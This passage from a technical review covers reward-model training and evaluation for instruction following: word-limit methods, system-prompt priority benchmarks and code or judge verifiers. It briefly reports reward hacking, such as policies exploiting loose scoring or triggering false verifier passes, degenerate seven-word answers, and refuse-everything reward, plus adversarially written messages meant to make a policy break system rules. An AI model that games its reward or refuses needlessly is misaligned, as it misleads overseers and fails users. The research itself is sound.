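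The obvious remedy is to train on preference pairs whose prompts contain limits. Yuan and colleagues had proposed this in *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024), after observing that language models responded to words like "concise" but often missed numerical limits. Their method, LIFT, adds a maximum length to the prompts of existing preference pairs. If only the rejected answer meets the limit, LIFT reverses the preference. LIFT-plus, a version by Cai and colleagues, also adds minimum lengths. It raised accuracy on word limits from about 50% to between 84% and 95%.

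So the ordinary models failed largely because their training data lacked relevant pairs. A scalar reward model can learn to compare an answer's length with a stated limit, at least when the two answers differ by more than a few words.

To measure the harm from this, Cai and colleagues built a second test from the original human preferences. GPT-4o turned each pair into two new pairs with the same content, with the better answer shorter in one and longer in the other. Twenty volunteers judged ten pairs each and agreed with 90.5% of the labels. A model that judged only by length would score 50%, and the ordinary reward models scored 54% to 61%.

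Cai and colleagues conclude that pairs with word limits lower this accuracy, but their results are mixed. They trained four base models on three versions of the pairs, and six of the twelve resulting scores are lower than the ordinary model's while six are higher. The largest drop was for Llama-3.1-8B, from 59.0% to 50.3%. The drop is clearer on HH-RLHF, a preference dataset from Anthropic, where LIFT-plus lowered accuracy by 0.6, 5.1 and 4.8 points on the three models tested.

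### One answer under two prompts

Reversing a preference because of a word limit can teach a reward model that the worse answer is better. Cai and colleagues avoid this by comparing one answer under two prompts. They take the preferred answer $y_w$ and add a limit that it breaks, giving the prompt $x_1$. The answer should score lower with $x_1$ than with the original prompt x. They also take the rejected answer $y_l$ and add a limit that it meets, giving $x_2$. This answer should score higher with $x_2$ than with x. The loss, which they call response-conditioned Bradley-Terry, is

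$$-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x_1,y_w)\big)-\lambda\log\sigma\big(r(x_2,y_l)-r(x,y_l)\big)$$

where σ is the function that turns a score difference into a probability in the Bradley-Terry model, and λ sets the weight of the second term. Training also includes the ordinary preference pairs.

Each comparison contains the same answer twice, so a(y) cancels and neither polish nor length by itself can lower the loss. The model could still use c(x) as a shortcut. With only the first kind of comparison, it could learn to lower the score whenever a prompt contains a limit, whether or not the answer meets it. When Cai and colleagues trained on one kind alone, adding a limit lowered the score even of answers that met it, and accuracy on word limits was between 33% and 46%. Including both kinds blocks the shortcut, because lowering the score whenever a limit appears reduces the loss on one kind but increases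 it on the other.

A subtler shortcut remains. An answer is more likely to break a maximum of 20 words than one of 500, so a model could lower the loss by giving low scores to prompts with tight limits, whatever the answer. But that would not help on the test, where both versions of an answer share one prompt. With both kinds of comparison, the results were:

| Base model | Limits, ordinary | Limits, LIFT-plus | Limits, two prompts | Quality, ordinary | Quality, two prompts |
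|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 52.4% | 87.2% | 86.2% | 59.1% | 69.6% |
| Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct | 51.8% | 86.5% | 84.6% | 60.8% | 71.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 52.2% | 84.9% | 88.1% | 54.3% | 70.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 52.9% | 84.0% | 92.3% | 59.3% | 73.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 51.9% | 91.3% | 88.5% | 59.0% | 70.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 49.0% | 95.2% | 93.3% | 55.6% | 72.4% |

The new objective did about as well as LIFT-plus on word limits, and accuracy on quality rose by 10 to 17 points instead of falling. On HH-RLHF, quality accuracy rose by only 3 to 6 points. The known drawback is extra computation, because the method roughly doubles the number of training pairs. There may be other drawbacks, since the quality test contains only rewritten chat answers, and a loss of accuracy on factual errors or safety, for example, could have gone unnoticed.

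Cai and colleagues also varied the number of added comparisons. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, adding 40% of them raised accuracy on quality from 59.3% to 68.1%, most of the gain from the full set, which reached 73.1%. When they kept all the comparisons with a broken limit and gradually added those with a met one, accuracy on word limits rose quickly, then more slowly once around 30% had been added. But training and testing used the same fixed sentences, and nearly all the tests concerned length. The results therefore don't show whether a model trained this way could handle a limit worded differently, such as "keep it to a hundred words", or another kind of constraint, such as a ban on bullet points.

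In a further test, Cai and colleagues kept pairs of answers fixed and tried eight maximum lengths, from 20 words below the shorter answer to 20 above the longer one. The shorter answer's lead should grow only when the limit falls between the two lengths. For example, the plain tide answer, at 44 words, should gain nothing over a 130-word answer from a limit of 30 words, which both break, or 150 words, which both meet. With the two-prompt models, the average lead grew and then returned to its starting level. With LIFT-plus, it grew but did not return, so the presence of a limit shifted the ranking even when both answers met it. These averages don't show whether a model can tell 99 words from 101 in a single case.

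### Removing length bias and enforcing a limit

Researchers studying length bias usually try to make the reward independent of length. A reward that was completely independent of length could not enforce a limit like "under 100 words", because a 90-word and a 130-word version with the same content would get the same score.

ODIN is a 2024 method that separates length from quality during training. In the five models for which Cai and colleagues report accuracy on both quality and word limits, ODIN raised accuracy on quality by 1 to 12.5 points, but its accuracy on word limits stayed between 49% and 58%.

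Researchers who study length bias know that length should sometimes affect a reward model's score. Fein and colleagues aim to remove its effect only when correctness is held fixed, and they reject "global length neutrality". This goal is sensible for the math questions they used, but a user who sets a word limit wants two correct answers to score differently if only one is within the limit. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, question whether the correlation between length and preference should be exactly zero, partly because users sometimes ask for longer, more detailed answers.

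Adaptive methods let the prompt determine how much length counts. In its simplest form, an adaptive reward would be

$$r(x,y) = q(x,y) + w(x)\,\ell(y)$$

where q is quality, ℓ(y) is the number of words, and w(x) is a weight that a part of the model derives from the prompt. The weight could be positive for "explain in detail", negative for "be brief" and zero otherwise. That suits vague requests. With a limit of 100 words, however, a negative weight also rewards cutting a compliant answer from 90 words to 10. Enforcing the limit takes a step:

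$$r(x,y) = q(x,y) - P\cdot\mathbf{1}[\ell(y) > N(x)]$$

where N(x) is the user's limit and P the penalty for exceeding it. This reward is indifferent to length everywhere except at the limit. Removing length bias and enforcing limits are therefore compatible goals, and a reward model needs both: the first so that padding earns nothing, the second so that the 101st word costs something.

The difference matters a great deal once a policy trains on these preferences. Cai and colleagues trained policies by DPO and tested them on AlpacaEval-LI, a benchmark from Yuan and colleagues that sets a maximum length for each prompt, 180 words on average. (The limit is the length of the shortest of three answers, by GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Mistral Large.) GPT-4o judged whether each policy's answers were better than those the same model gave before DPO. The results for Llama 3.1 8B, starting from the raw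 model and from Meta's instruction-trained version, were:

| DPO training | Raw: limits met | Raw: mean words | Raw: judged better | Instruct: limits met | Instruct: mean words | Instruct: judged better |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs | 13.6% | 424 | 35.4% | 87.7% | 150 | 43.9% |
| Ordinary pairs, length penalty | 27.7% | 519 | 47.9% | 87.0% | 151 | 43.8% |
| LIFT-plus | 98.8% | 7 | 0.3% | 100% | 35 | 1.0% |
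| Two prompts | 94.5% | 119 | 65.0% | 100% | 90 | 64.7% |

A general length penalty did little to improve compliance. The raw model still broke 72% of the limits, and the instruction-trained model did no better with the penalty than without it. LIFT-plus produced nearly perfect compliance but almost useless answers, which in one case averaged seven words. A seven-word answer meets a 180-word limit, so a benchmark that counted only violations would rank this policy first. The two-prompt method kept most of the compliance, and GPT-4o preferred its answers to the original model's about 65% of the time.

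The table also shows that, with ordinary preference pairs, the raw model broke 86% of the word limits and the instruction-trained model broke 12%. This suggests that most of the ability to respect a word limit came from Meta's earlier training, not from ordinary preferences about chat answers.

### Forbidden words and exact formats

Neither RMGAP nor the length experiments include a banned word or a required layout. Cai and colleagues did test their method on format, using multiple-choice questions with formatting requirements. A program applied a random format to either the correct or the incorrect option, and they measured how often the reward model still chose the correct one. Ordinary models did so 76% to 82% of the time and the two-prompt models 79% to 89%, so the method made formatting less of a distraction. This does not show whether these models would mark down an answer for using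 the wrong format, just as ODIN's lower sensitivity to length did not make it enforce length limits.

The two prompts that ban and require "gravity" would make it easy to test whether a reward model penalizes forbidden words. If a model got credit for a pair of answers only when it ranked them correctly under both prompts, a model that ignores the prompt would score zero.

Comparing scores under the ban with scores under a third prompt that doesn't mention the word would show whether the ban raises the score of the answer that breaks it. This could happen if the reward model favors answers that share vocabulary with the prompt, since "Do not use the word 'gravity'" contains the word. The first two prompts alone could not distinguish this error from a ban that has no effect.

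Some format requirements can't be sensibly reversed. If one answer is valid JSON and the other lacks a closing bracket, no sensible user would ask for the broken one, but the researcher can still delete the requirement. If the valid answer outscores the broken one by the same margin whether the user asks for JSON or just for the data, the requirement adds nothing to the penalty, and the reward model may penalize broken syntax regardless of the instruction. A useful test would also include an answer in well-written prose, which is acceptable when the user only wants the data but unusable when another program has to read it. Its score should fall sharply when the JSON requirement is added.

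## Tests on system prompts and multi-turn conversations

A rule in a system prompt or an early message can still apply many messages later. A reward model then has to find the rule, determine whether it still applies and, if a later message contradicts it, identify which instruction has priority.

*MultiChallenge* (Sirdeshmukh, Deshpande et al., 2025) gives an example of a rule that persists across turns. A user organizing a children's film festival asks the assistant never to recommend films with a UK age rating of 15 or 18. Later the user asks for historical films that show diverse cultures. That request doesn't mention ratings, so a reward model that relied on it alone would have no basis for penalizing a recommendation of a film rated 15.

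IF-RewardBench contains cases where two instructions conflict. In one, the system prompt requires exactly one sentence in double quotation marks, but the user asks why Algiers is the best place for a vacation and requests at least two sentences in single quotation marks. No answer can satisfy both. Wen and colleagues give the system prompt priority, so the one-sentence answer ranks higher, although the order would be reversed without the system prompt.

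Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, a paper from OpenAI, define this priority formally. Their order is system, developer, user, then tools such as a search engine. Let B₀ be the set of all possible answers and Cᵢ the set of answers that satisfy the instructions of role i. Going down the order,

$$B_i = \begin{cases} B_{i-1}\cap C_i & \text{if some answer remains} \\ B_{i-1} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

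This definition discards too much if Cᵢ covers a whole message. No one-sentence answer satisfies everything in the Algiers message, so the formula would discard the user's question along with the instruction about quotation marks. The definition works if each instruction gets its own step. *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models* (2025) also says that the model should reject the conflicting parts of a user's prompt and still help with the rest.

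### Results on IF-RewardBench

Of the 842 instructions in IF-RewardBench, 202 are multi-turn conversations and 247 have a system prompt. The table shows Kendall correlations for ranking whole answers and, where available, for scoring them with a checklist.

| Model | Single requests, whole answers | Multi-turn, whole answers | System prompt, whole answers | Multi-turn, checklist | System prompt, checklist |
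|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.589 | 0.460 | 0.489 | 0.599 | 0.555 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.521 | 0.438 | 0.410 | 0.510 | 0.523 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.397 | 0.257 | 0.208 | 0.412 | 0.415 |
| GLM-4.6 | 0.359 | 0.263 | 0.189 | 0.428 | 0.409 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.098 | 0.127 | −0.062 | 0.214 | 0.296 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 0.153 | 0.205 | 0.039 | – | – |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | 0.109 | 0.208 | 0.054 | – | – |

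On system prompts, the two dedicated reward models at the bottom of the table ranked about 52% and 53% of pairs correctly. With 247 instructions, the margin of error is up to 6 points, so neither result is clearly better than guessing. Llama 3.3 70B, a general model used as a judge, ranked about 47% correctly, and Gemini 3 Flash ranked about 74% correctly.

Both reward models got about 40% of pairs wrong on multi-turn conversations. That is slightly better than on single requests, but the difference is within the margin of error. These figures have no independent check, because none of the five earlier benchmarks that Wen and colleagues list for comparison, including RewardBench 2's Precise IF and PPE, contains system prompts or multi-turn conversations.

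When given a checklist, the four strongest judges in the table did about as well on system prompts and long conversations as on single requests, so their main difficulty is identifying which rules apply.

A judge with a checklist never has to choose between the system prompt and the user, because the checklist settles that in advance. For the Algiers prompt, it has three items: double quotation marks, fewer than two sentences, and at least one sentence. It omits the user's format requests. Annotators also had instructions to delete any rule from earlier in a conversation that no longer applied.

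### Rankings when the instructions conflict

Fifty of the 247 system-prompt instructions come from IHEval, a benchmark for instruction priority, and they often contain a conflict. Wen and colleagues report whole-answer rankings on this subset for sixteen models. Fourteen have negative correlations, which means they ranked the answers worse than chance would.

The results for the other 197 instructions follow by subtraction, if the published score is a plain average over instructions:

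$$\tau_{\text{other}} = \frac{247\,\tau_{\text{all}} - 50\,\tau_{\text{IHEval}}}{197}$$

| Model | From IHEval | Other system prompts (estimate) | Single requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.161 | 0.57 | 0.589 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.211 | 0.46 | 0.521 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | −0.474 | 0.38 | 0.397 |
| GLM-4.6 | −0.568 | 0.38 | 0.359 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.397 | 0.02 | 0.098 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | −0.489 | 0.17 | 0.153 |
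| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | −0.406 | 0.17 | 0.109 |

Without the IHEval cases, system prompts were about as hard for most of these models as single requests. Most of the benefit of a checklist also disappears, since DeepSeek-V3.2's estimated 0.38 on the remaining cases is close to the 0.415 it reached with a checklist on all system-prompt cases. So priority, rather than the presence of a system prompt, seems to cause most of the drop. Distance can't be the reason, because the IHEval cases have at most two turns and three constraints.

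The judges' written explanations support this, because they show judges detecting a violation of the system prompt and excusing it. On the Algiers pair, GLM-4.6 correctly noted that one answer followed the system prompt and the other followed the user, then chose the second because the user's latest and more specific instruction should take priority. Gemini 3 Flash favored the system prompt in that case, but it sided with the user in another conflict, where the system prompt required three bullet points and the user asked for five. Its explanation described every difference between the two sets of rules.

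Skywork's score of −0.489 means it ranked only 26% of pairs correctly. A reward model that ignored all format rules should rank about 50% correctly, so Skywork may well be enforcing the user's rules instead of the system prompt's. Other features of the answers could also contribute, such as in the Algiers pair, where the violating answer is much longer and more informative. Deleting the user's format request while keeping both answers would separate the two explanations. If Skywork still preferred the longer answer, the user's rule would not be the reason.

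Fifty instructions from a single source are enough to show that the problem exists, but not to show how common it is in practice. A useful follow-up would compare the judges' rankings with and without a sentence in their prompt stating the order of priority.

### Judging a long conversation through one question

MultiChallenge provides independent evidence that judges do better when someone else has worked out which requirements apply. Of its 273 conversations, which run up to ten turns, 69 test whether the model still follows an instruction from the first message. For each conversation, a person wrote one yes-or-no question that a judge can answer from the final response alone.

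Judges agreed with experienced raters 93% of the time when given these questions, but only 36% of the time when given the raw conversation. A judge that passed nearly everything would also score about 36%, because even the best policy passed only 41.4% of the conversations. Sirdeshmukh and colleagues suspect that models which fail a task themselves can't reliably judge others on it. The judges date from around 2024, and at least three of six leading models had failed each conversation, so current judges would probably do better on ordinary conversations.

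In a deployed system, a person or model still has to write the question or checklist. In *AdvancedIF*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Meta's Llama 4 Maverick to write checklists, using thousands of expert-written ones. Training raised its F1 score against experts' checklists for other prompts from 0.639 to 0.790, but it still missed or invented a fair number of criteria. If the checklist in the Algiers case includes the user's single quotation marks, even a perfect judge will enforce the wrong rule.

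### Tests of policies and their graders

Several benchmarks for policy models include conversations with system prompts or multiple turns, and Wen and colleagues took some of their instructions from these benchmarks. The benchmarks' scores can be no more reliable than the graders that assign them.

*SysBench* (Qin, Zhang et al., 2024) contains 500 system prompts, each with five user messages, and 549 of the 2,500 messages conflict with their system prompt. GPT-4o grades the answers using a hand-written checklist for each message, and its verdicts matched people's more than 94% of the time. That agreement rate is less impressive for strong policies. GPT-4o met 87.1% of constraints when tested as a policy, so a grader that passed everything would be right about 87% of the time on GPT-4o's answers.

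The GPT-4o policy obeyed every relevant system rule on 77.8% of messages that fit the system prompt and 71.4% of those that conflicted with it. (Newer policies should do better. Peng and colleagues, for example, report gains on SysBench after training with VERIF.) SysBench also has a stability score, the average share of a conversation's five turns completed before the first failure. GPT-4o's was only 54.4%, which sounds like a model that gradually forgets its instructions. But its success rate over all messages was 76.4%, and if every turn succeeded independently at that rate, the expected stability score would be

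$$\frac{0.764 + 0.764^2 + 0.764^3 + 0.764^4 + 0.764^5}{5} \approx 0.48$$

A constant failure rate is therefore more than enough to explain the low score. Performance still declined somewhat, from about 83% on the first turn to an average of 75% on the next four.

*Multi-IF* (He, Jin and colleagues, 2024) extends IFEval to 4,501 three-turn conversations in eight languages. Programs check the constraints, so the grading doesn't depend on a judge's interpretation. Every policy tested failed more often with each turn. The accuracy of OpenAI's o1-preview fell from 87.7% on the first turn to 70.7% on the third.

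AdvancedIF has 736 multi-turn conversations and 507 with a system prompt. Experts wrote all the prompts and criteria, and kept only prompts on which a model had failed. The system-prompt conversations average 11 turns and almost 10 criteria, all of which apply to the final answer. OpenAI's o3-mini grades each criterion, and an answer passes only if it meets them all, so one wrong verdict can change the result. On a separate set of human verdicts, o3-mini's average F1 score was 0.723, compared with 0.515 for Llama 4 Maverick without special training.

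The newest of these tests, *ComplexIF* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), measures the effects of conversation length and the number of constraints separately. It placed one to three constraints, checked by code, in conversations of four to ten turns and scored only the final answer. The 14 policies tested met all constraints on an average of 33.4% of tasks with one constraint, 20.5% with two and 12.5% with three. Conversation length made no detectable difference, and the policies broke early constraints no more often than recent ones.

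This seems to contradict Multi-IF, but the designs differ. In ComplexIF, a strong model wrote the earlier replies, and the researchers kept only tasks that a strong model could solve within eight attempts. That filter could have removed some conversations where distance causes failures. In an ordinary conversation, a policy also builds on its own mistakes. When Qin and colleagues replaced a policy's earlier replies with correct ones, its later answers generally improved, mainly in conversations where each turn depended on the last. In *SEQUOR*, a 2026 benchmark cited by Xu and colleagues, accuracy falls over 50 turns.

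The second part of ComplexIF has 1,471 tasks, 529 of them with a system prompt, and LLM judges grade most of the criteria. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-OSS 120B graded the same answers, and any two of them agreed on 94% to 96% of criteria. But each judge passed about 90% of criteria, so they would often agree by chance, and Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this, was only 0.53 to 0.64. The choice of judge moved a policy's score by 7.1 points on average, though the policies' ranking hardly changed. These judges are good enough to compare policies over thousands of criteria, but their disagreement matters more in training, where the reward depends on individual verdicts.

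### System prompts in preference data

A reward model can enforce system prompts only if it has learned to do so from its training pairs or from the underlying language model. The public dataset HH-RLHF consists of dialogues between a person and an assistant, with no system prompts. But the public dataset SystemCheck, used in *HIPO* (Chen, Luo and colleagues, 2026), includes system prompts with preferred and rejected answers.

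Just adding system prompts to the data might not help. When a system prompt conflicts with the user's request, raters who imagine themselves as the user may prefer the answer that gives them what they asked for. The reward model would then learn from their labels to put the user's request above the system prompt. The figure to measure for any dataset is therefore the share of pairs in which an answer wins because it follows a system rule over the user's wishes.

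The chat template, which joins the messages into one text and marks who wrote each, can be another obstacle. Llama 3.1's template accepts a system prompt, so Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B can at least receive one. Several older reward models are built on Gemma 2, whose template rejects system messages. Developers using these models have to put the system prompt's rules in the user's message, where no marker shows their higher priority.

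Marking text as a system prompt may not be enough either. When Qin and colleagues moved system prompts into the user's role, the share of language models' attention that went to the text barely changed. They conclude that how well models follow system prompts depends more on training data than on the marker. Attention is an indirect measure of influence, and they examined policies rather than reward models, but reward models inherit the same markers from the language models they start from.

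### Training rewards for instruction priority

Recent training methods mostly avoid asking a general reward model to decide between conflicting instructions. Guo and colleagues train on tasks where a short program checks the higher-priority rule, such as "You must include the word 'kiwi'". A second language model writes a lower-priority message designed to make the policy break the rule, tests it on the current policy and revises it. The program scores the response correctly whatever that message contains, because the researchers built the priority into the code. Other tasks penalize needless refusals, since a policy could otherwise earn reward by refusing everything.

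Training GPT-5 mini this way raised its score on a separate test of system-user conflicts from 0.84 to 0.95. Its score on conflicts between system and developer messages stayed at 0.86. However, a score meant to reflect users' preferences about style fell from 0.46 to 0.40, and the win rate against OpenAI's older o1 model in ordinary chats fell from 71% to 66%. Guo and colleagues call these regressions slight. They don't isolate the cause, so the drops could come from stricter obedience or from some other effect of the training.

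*Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models* also uses reinforcement learning with checkable rewards. Claude 4 Sonnet rewrites half of the user prompts to conflict with the system prompt. Because the other half don't conflict, a policy can't earn full reward by always ignoring the user's instructions. *SyRuP* (2026) instead uses a reward to steer a model while it writes, and its tests include IHEval's rule-following cases.

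HIPO handles soft rules, which no program can check, by calling a judge twice. One call scores compliance with the system prompt and ignores the user's request. The other scores usefulness to the user and ignores the system prompt. Training then maximizes usefulness while keeping average compliance above a threshold τ. A weight λ on the compliance score changes as training proceeds:

$$\lambda_{t+1} = \max\big(0,\; \lambda_t - \eta\,(\bar r_{\text{sys}} - \tau)\big)$$

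where η sets the step size and $\bar r_{\text{sys}}$ is the current average compliance. If compliance is too low, λ rises, and violations cost more until the policy improves. This addresses the problem of a penalty that is too small to outweigh polish, because nobody has to choose its size in advance. But the threshold applies to an average. With τ at 0.9, a policy could comply perfectly nine times and ignore the system prompt completely the tenth.

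Chen and colleagues report gains in both compliance and usefulness on five models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. They use judges because they believe a reward model for such varied rules would need a prohibitively large preference dataset, but they don't test this claim. Cai and colleagues' results suggest otherwise, at least for word limits, since automatically generated pairs were enough to teach a scalar reward model the rule. The same approach could work for teaching a reward model to prioritize the system prompt over the user's message. A program could take two answers that follow opposite format rules, put one rule in the system prompt and the other in the user's message, and label the answer that follows the system prompt as better. It could then swap the rules and reverse the label. A reward model that always favored the user's rule would get every such pair wrong.

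## Comparisons of code checks, language-model judges and checklists

A developer who doesn't trust a general reward model to penalize violations can check the constraints separately and feed the results into the reward. The checker can be a hand-written function, code that a language model writes for each prompt, a language-model judge, a smaller model trained as a critic, or a hybrid of code and a judge. In the published comparisons, code does better on length and wording and judges do better on style and content, so the hybrid does best overall.

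### Hand-written functions

IFEval checks each type of constraint with a hand-written function, and each prompt comes with settings for that function, such as "at least" and "400" for a minimum of 400 words. The functions take almost no compute to run and always return the same result for the same response. But someone has to write and test each one, and IFEval doesn't check requests outside its 25 types.

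A correct function with the wrong settings still gives wrong verdicts. Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, list 49 of IFEval's 541 prompts that needed revision. Of these, 29 have a minor flaw: the prompt requires all capitals or all lower case but doesn't mention that the function also requires the answer to be in English. Five have a worse flaw, because the prompt contradicts the settings. One of these prompts requires the letter "o" at least six times, while the function passes only answers with fewer than six. Used as a reward, that check would train a policy to break the rule. Another six prompts combine constraints that no answer can meet together, such as repeating a request that contains commas without using any commas.

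When the checking functions themselves err, they mostly fail compliant answers. In *CAPITU* (2026), a Portuguese benchmark in the style of IFEval, a person judged 100 answers without seeing the program's results. The person agreed with all 53 of the program's passes but found that 8 of its 47 failures, about one in six, were compliant answers. With only 53 passes, the true rate of wrong passes could still be as high as 6%. *Instruction Stacking Collapse* (2026) compared 19 functions with human labels on 15 to 31 answers each. Eighteen matched every label, one of them only after it was fixed to stop counting the line that opens a code block as a title. The other function, which checks for at least two named sources, wrongly failed 3 of 15 answers.

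Formatting marks cause several of these errors. In one CAPITU example, the answer had to begin with the word "Observando", but the function counted "#", the heading mark, as the first word.

Two programs can also define a word differently. The simplest method splits the text at spaces, so "It's a well-known twice-a-day rise" has five words. Counting every unbroken run of letters gives nine, because the apostrophe and the hyphens separate words. Splitting at spaces also counts a free-standing dash or bullet mark as a word. The choice of method determines whether an answer near the limit passes.

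A rule such as "about 200 words" has no exact meaning until someone chooses a tolerance. An answer of 225 words fails if the tolerance is 10% either way, as on IF-RewardBench, but passes if it is 15%. Code can apply either tolerance consistently, but it can't determine which one the user had in mind.

IFEval's loose scoring reduces errors caused by formatting marks, and it raised the 2023 score of Google's PaLM 2 S from 43.1% to 47.0% of prompts. Zhou and colleagues offer it only as a complement to strict scoring. Loose scoring would be risky as a reward, because a policy could learn to put a forbidden word, or fifty extra words, in an opening line that the scoring ignores. Strict scoring might teach the policy to avoid bold type, which would matter little to the user. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, Gupta and Joshi (2026) find that random errors mostly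 slow learning, while training can stall or collapse if the policy learns to trigger false passes.

### Code written for each prompt

A language model can write a new function to check whatever constraint the user sets, as long as code can check it. *Agentic Reward Modeling* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2025) describes a reward agent that does this. A language model first lists the hard constraints in the prompt and writes a Python function for each. If a function crashes, the model receives the error message and tries again. The agent then runs the functions on the answer, averages the results (1 for a pass, 0 for a failure), and adds the average to the score from ArmoRM, an ordinary reward model with 8 billion parameters. Another part of the agent checks facts, and a router selects the checks each prompt needs.

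IFBench (Tsinghua) was built to test the agent on constraints. It uses short requests from OpenAssistant conversations. GPT-4o worked three to five constraints into each request, covering content, style, length, keywords and format, and then wrote eight answers per request. Each pair contains one answer that meets every constraint and a rejected answer that breaks at least one. The table groups the pairs by the number of constraints the rejected answer breaks. The last column weights the published figures by the number of pairs.

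| Model | 3 or more broken (47 pairs) | 2 broken (133 pairs) | 1 broken (264 pairs) | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | 78.7% | 69.2% | 59.8% | 64.6% |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 87.2% | 68.4% | 56.1% | 63.1% |
| ArmoRM | 72.3% | 66.2% | 59.5% | 62.8% |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | 78.7% | 69.2% | 53.8% | 61.0% |
| GPT-4o as judge | 85.1% | 66.2% | 54.4% | 61.1% |
| o3-mini as judge | 81.9% | 76.3% | 64.6% | 69.9% |
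| Reward agent with GPT-4o mini | 78.7% | 69.2% | 78.0% | 75.5% |

The ordinary reward models usually detected an answer that broke three constraints, but did little better than chance when it broke only one. Adding the checks to ArmoRM raised its accuracy on pairs with one broken constraint from 59.5% to 78.0%, far more than the margin of error of 5 to 6 points. The gain came from the code, since the agent's overall accuracy fell to 60.4% when Peng and colleagues replaced the constraint checks with a plain score from GPT-4o mini.

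The labels may somewhat favor the agent. Peng and colleagues selected the compliant answers using what they call automated verification, but they give no details. If that verification relied on similar generated code, the agent would share its errors and score higher as a result. The router also makes mistakes, since accuracy rose to 77.5% when the researchers bypassed it and ran the constraint check on every prompt.

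Most of this code is simple. Peng and colleagues manually checked the functions generated for VERIF, a later method from the same group, and found almost no errors. Small errors are still possible, as the sample functions in their prompt show. One sample checks that "huge" appears three times by counting every occurrence of those four letters, so it also counts "hugely". Another searches for "open-source" and would miss "open source".

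Language models write worse checking code when tasks are more complicated. *VerifierBench* (2026) tested verifiers that language models wrote for AI agent tasks. In all 36 configurations, the verifiers accepted valid solutions less reliably than they rejected invalid ones, and most of the false rejections analyzed came from verifiers that rejected every solution. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026) extend the reward agent's approach in *RLAR*, where agents find reward models on the internet and write checking programs while the policy trains. They report gains of 10% to 60% on mathematics, coding, translation and dialogue, but those tasks don't measure compliance with constraints separately.

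### One constraint per judgment

A language-model judge can check constraints that code can't. Giving it one constraint per call makes each judgment simpler, but an answer with six constraints needs six calls. *IF-CRITIC* (Wen, Niu and colleagues, 2025) compared separate calls with giving the judge the whole checklist at once. The four test sets had 5,335 constraints, and the answers violated 1,275 of them. People labelled three of the sets, and IFEval-style functions labelled the fourth, which comes from Multi-IF. The table gives N-F1, the score for finding violations, averaged over the four sets.

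| Judge | One constraint per call | Whole checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.785 | 0.774 |
| o4-mini | 0.740 | 0.763 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.696 | 0.712 |
| QwQ-32B | 0.687 | 0.686 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.674 | 0.628 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.570 | 0.524 |
| GLM-4-32B | 0.494 | 0.462 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 0.446 | 0.395 |

Separate calls raised N-F1 by 0.03 to 0.05 for the four models at the bottom, which answer without extended reasoning. They made little difference for the four reasoning models at the top, so a developer who uses a reasoning judge can probably skip the extra calls. The gains were larger on RubricEval, but the way it was built favored separate calls.

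Even strong judges are less accurate than code on hard constraints. The best judge on the Multi-IF set, o4-mini, had an N-F1 of 0.900. The functions that supplied the labels would score 1 by definition and take far less compute to run.

Judges also tend to pass answers that break a constraint, whereas code tends to fail answers that satisfy it. Gupta and Joshi report a similar contrast on 500 competition mathematics problems. A rule-based checker failed 10.4% of correct answers and passed no wrong ones, while a judge failed 16.2% of correct answers and passed 33.6% of wrong ones. The prompt can reverse a judge's leniency. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) used a judge instructed to be strict about format and structure. People who reviewed 20 of the outputs found no clear violations, and wherever they disagreed with the judge, its verdict was too strict.

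### Trained critics

A developer can train a smaller model to imitate a strong judge, which moves most of the computation from every reward calculation to a single training run. Wen and colleagues built IF-Critic, a 14-billion-parameter model that gives a verdict and an explanation for every item on a checklist in one pass. A second model of the same size writes the checklist. In a manual check of 1,000 samples, 97.5% of its checklists were entirely correct.

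Wen and colleagues collected 55,000 complex instructions for training data, with two answers to each. DeepSeek-R1 then wrote five critiques of every answer. Two other language models reviewed each verdict and its explanation, and the researchers discarded the 11.3% that either model rejected. For length constraints, a program counted the words or characters in the relevant passage, and DeepSeek-R1 revised its critique to match. The researchers also dropped a constraint if fewer than 75% of the verdicts on it agreed. In a final manual check of 353 verdicts, 96% were right.

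After ordinary fine-tuning on these critiques, the critic was then trained on pairs of critiques that differed only where one had a wrong verdict. The word counts were the most important filtering step. Without them, the average of positive and negative F1 on the Multi-IF set fell from 0.895 to 0.825.

The critic's average N-F1 is 0.794, about the same as Gemini 3 Pro's 0.785. It did better than Gemini on two of the test sets and worse on the other two, including Multi-IF. Its main advantage is therefore speed. QwQ-32B took about 13 times as long as the critic to calculate rewards for preference training, and about three times as long per training step in GRPO, where each step also includes generating the policy's answers. A scalar reward model from Skywork was slightly faster than the critic in preference training and no faster in GRPO.

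Wen and colleagues also compared IF-Critic with dedicated reward models on pairs in which only one answer met every constraint. IF-Critic chose the correct answer in 88% to 98% of pairs, depending on the test set, and Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B did so in 57% to 71%. But Wen and colleagues removed every pair that IF-Critic scored as a tie. A tie usually means IF-Critic missed the violation, so the comparison leaves out many of its failures while still counting Skywork's on the remaining pairs.

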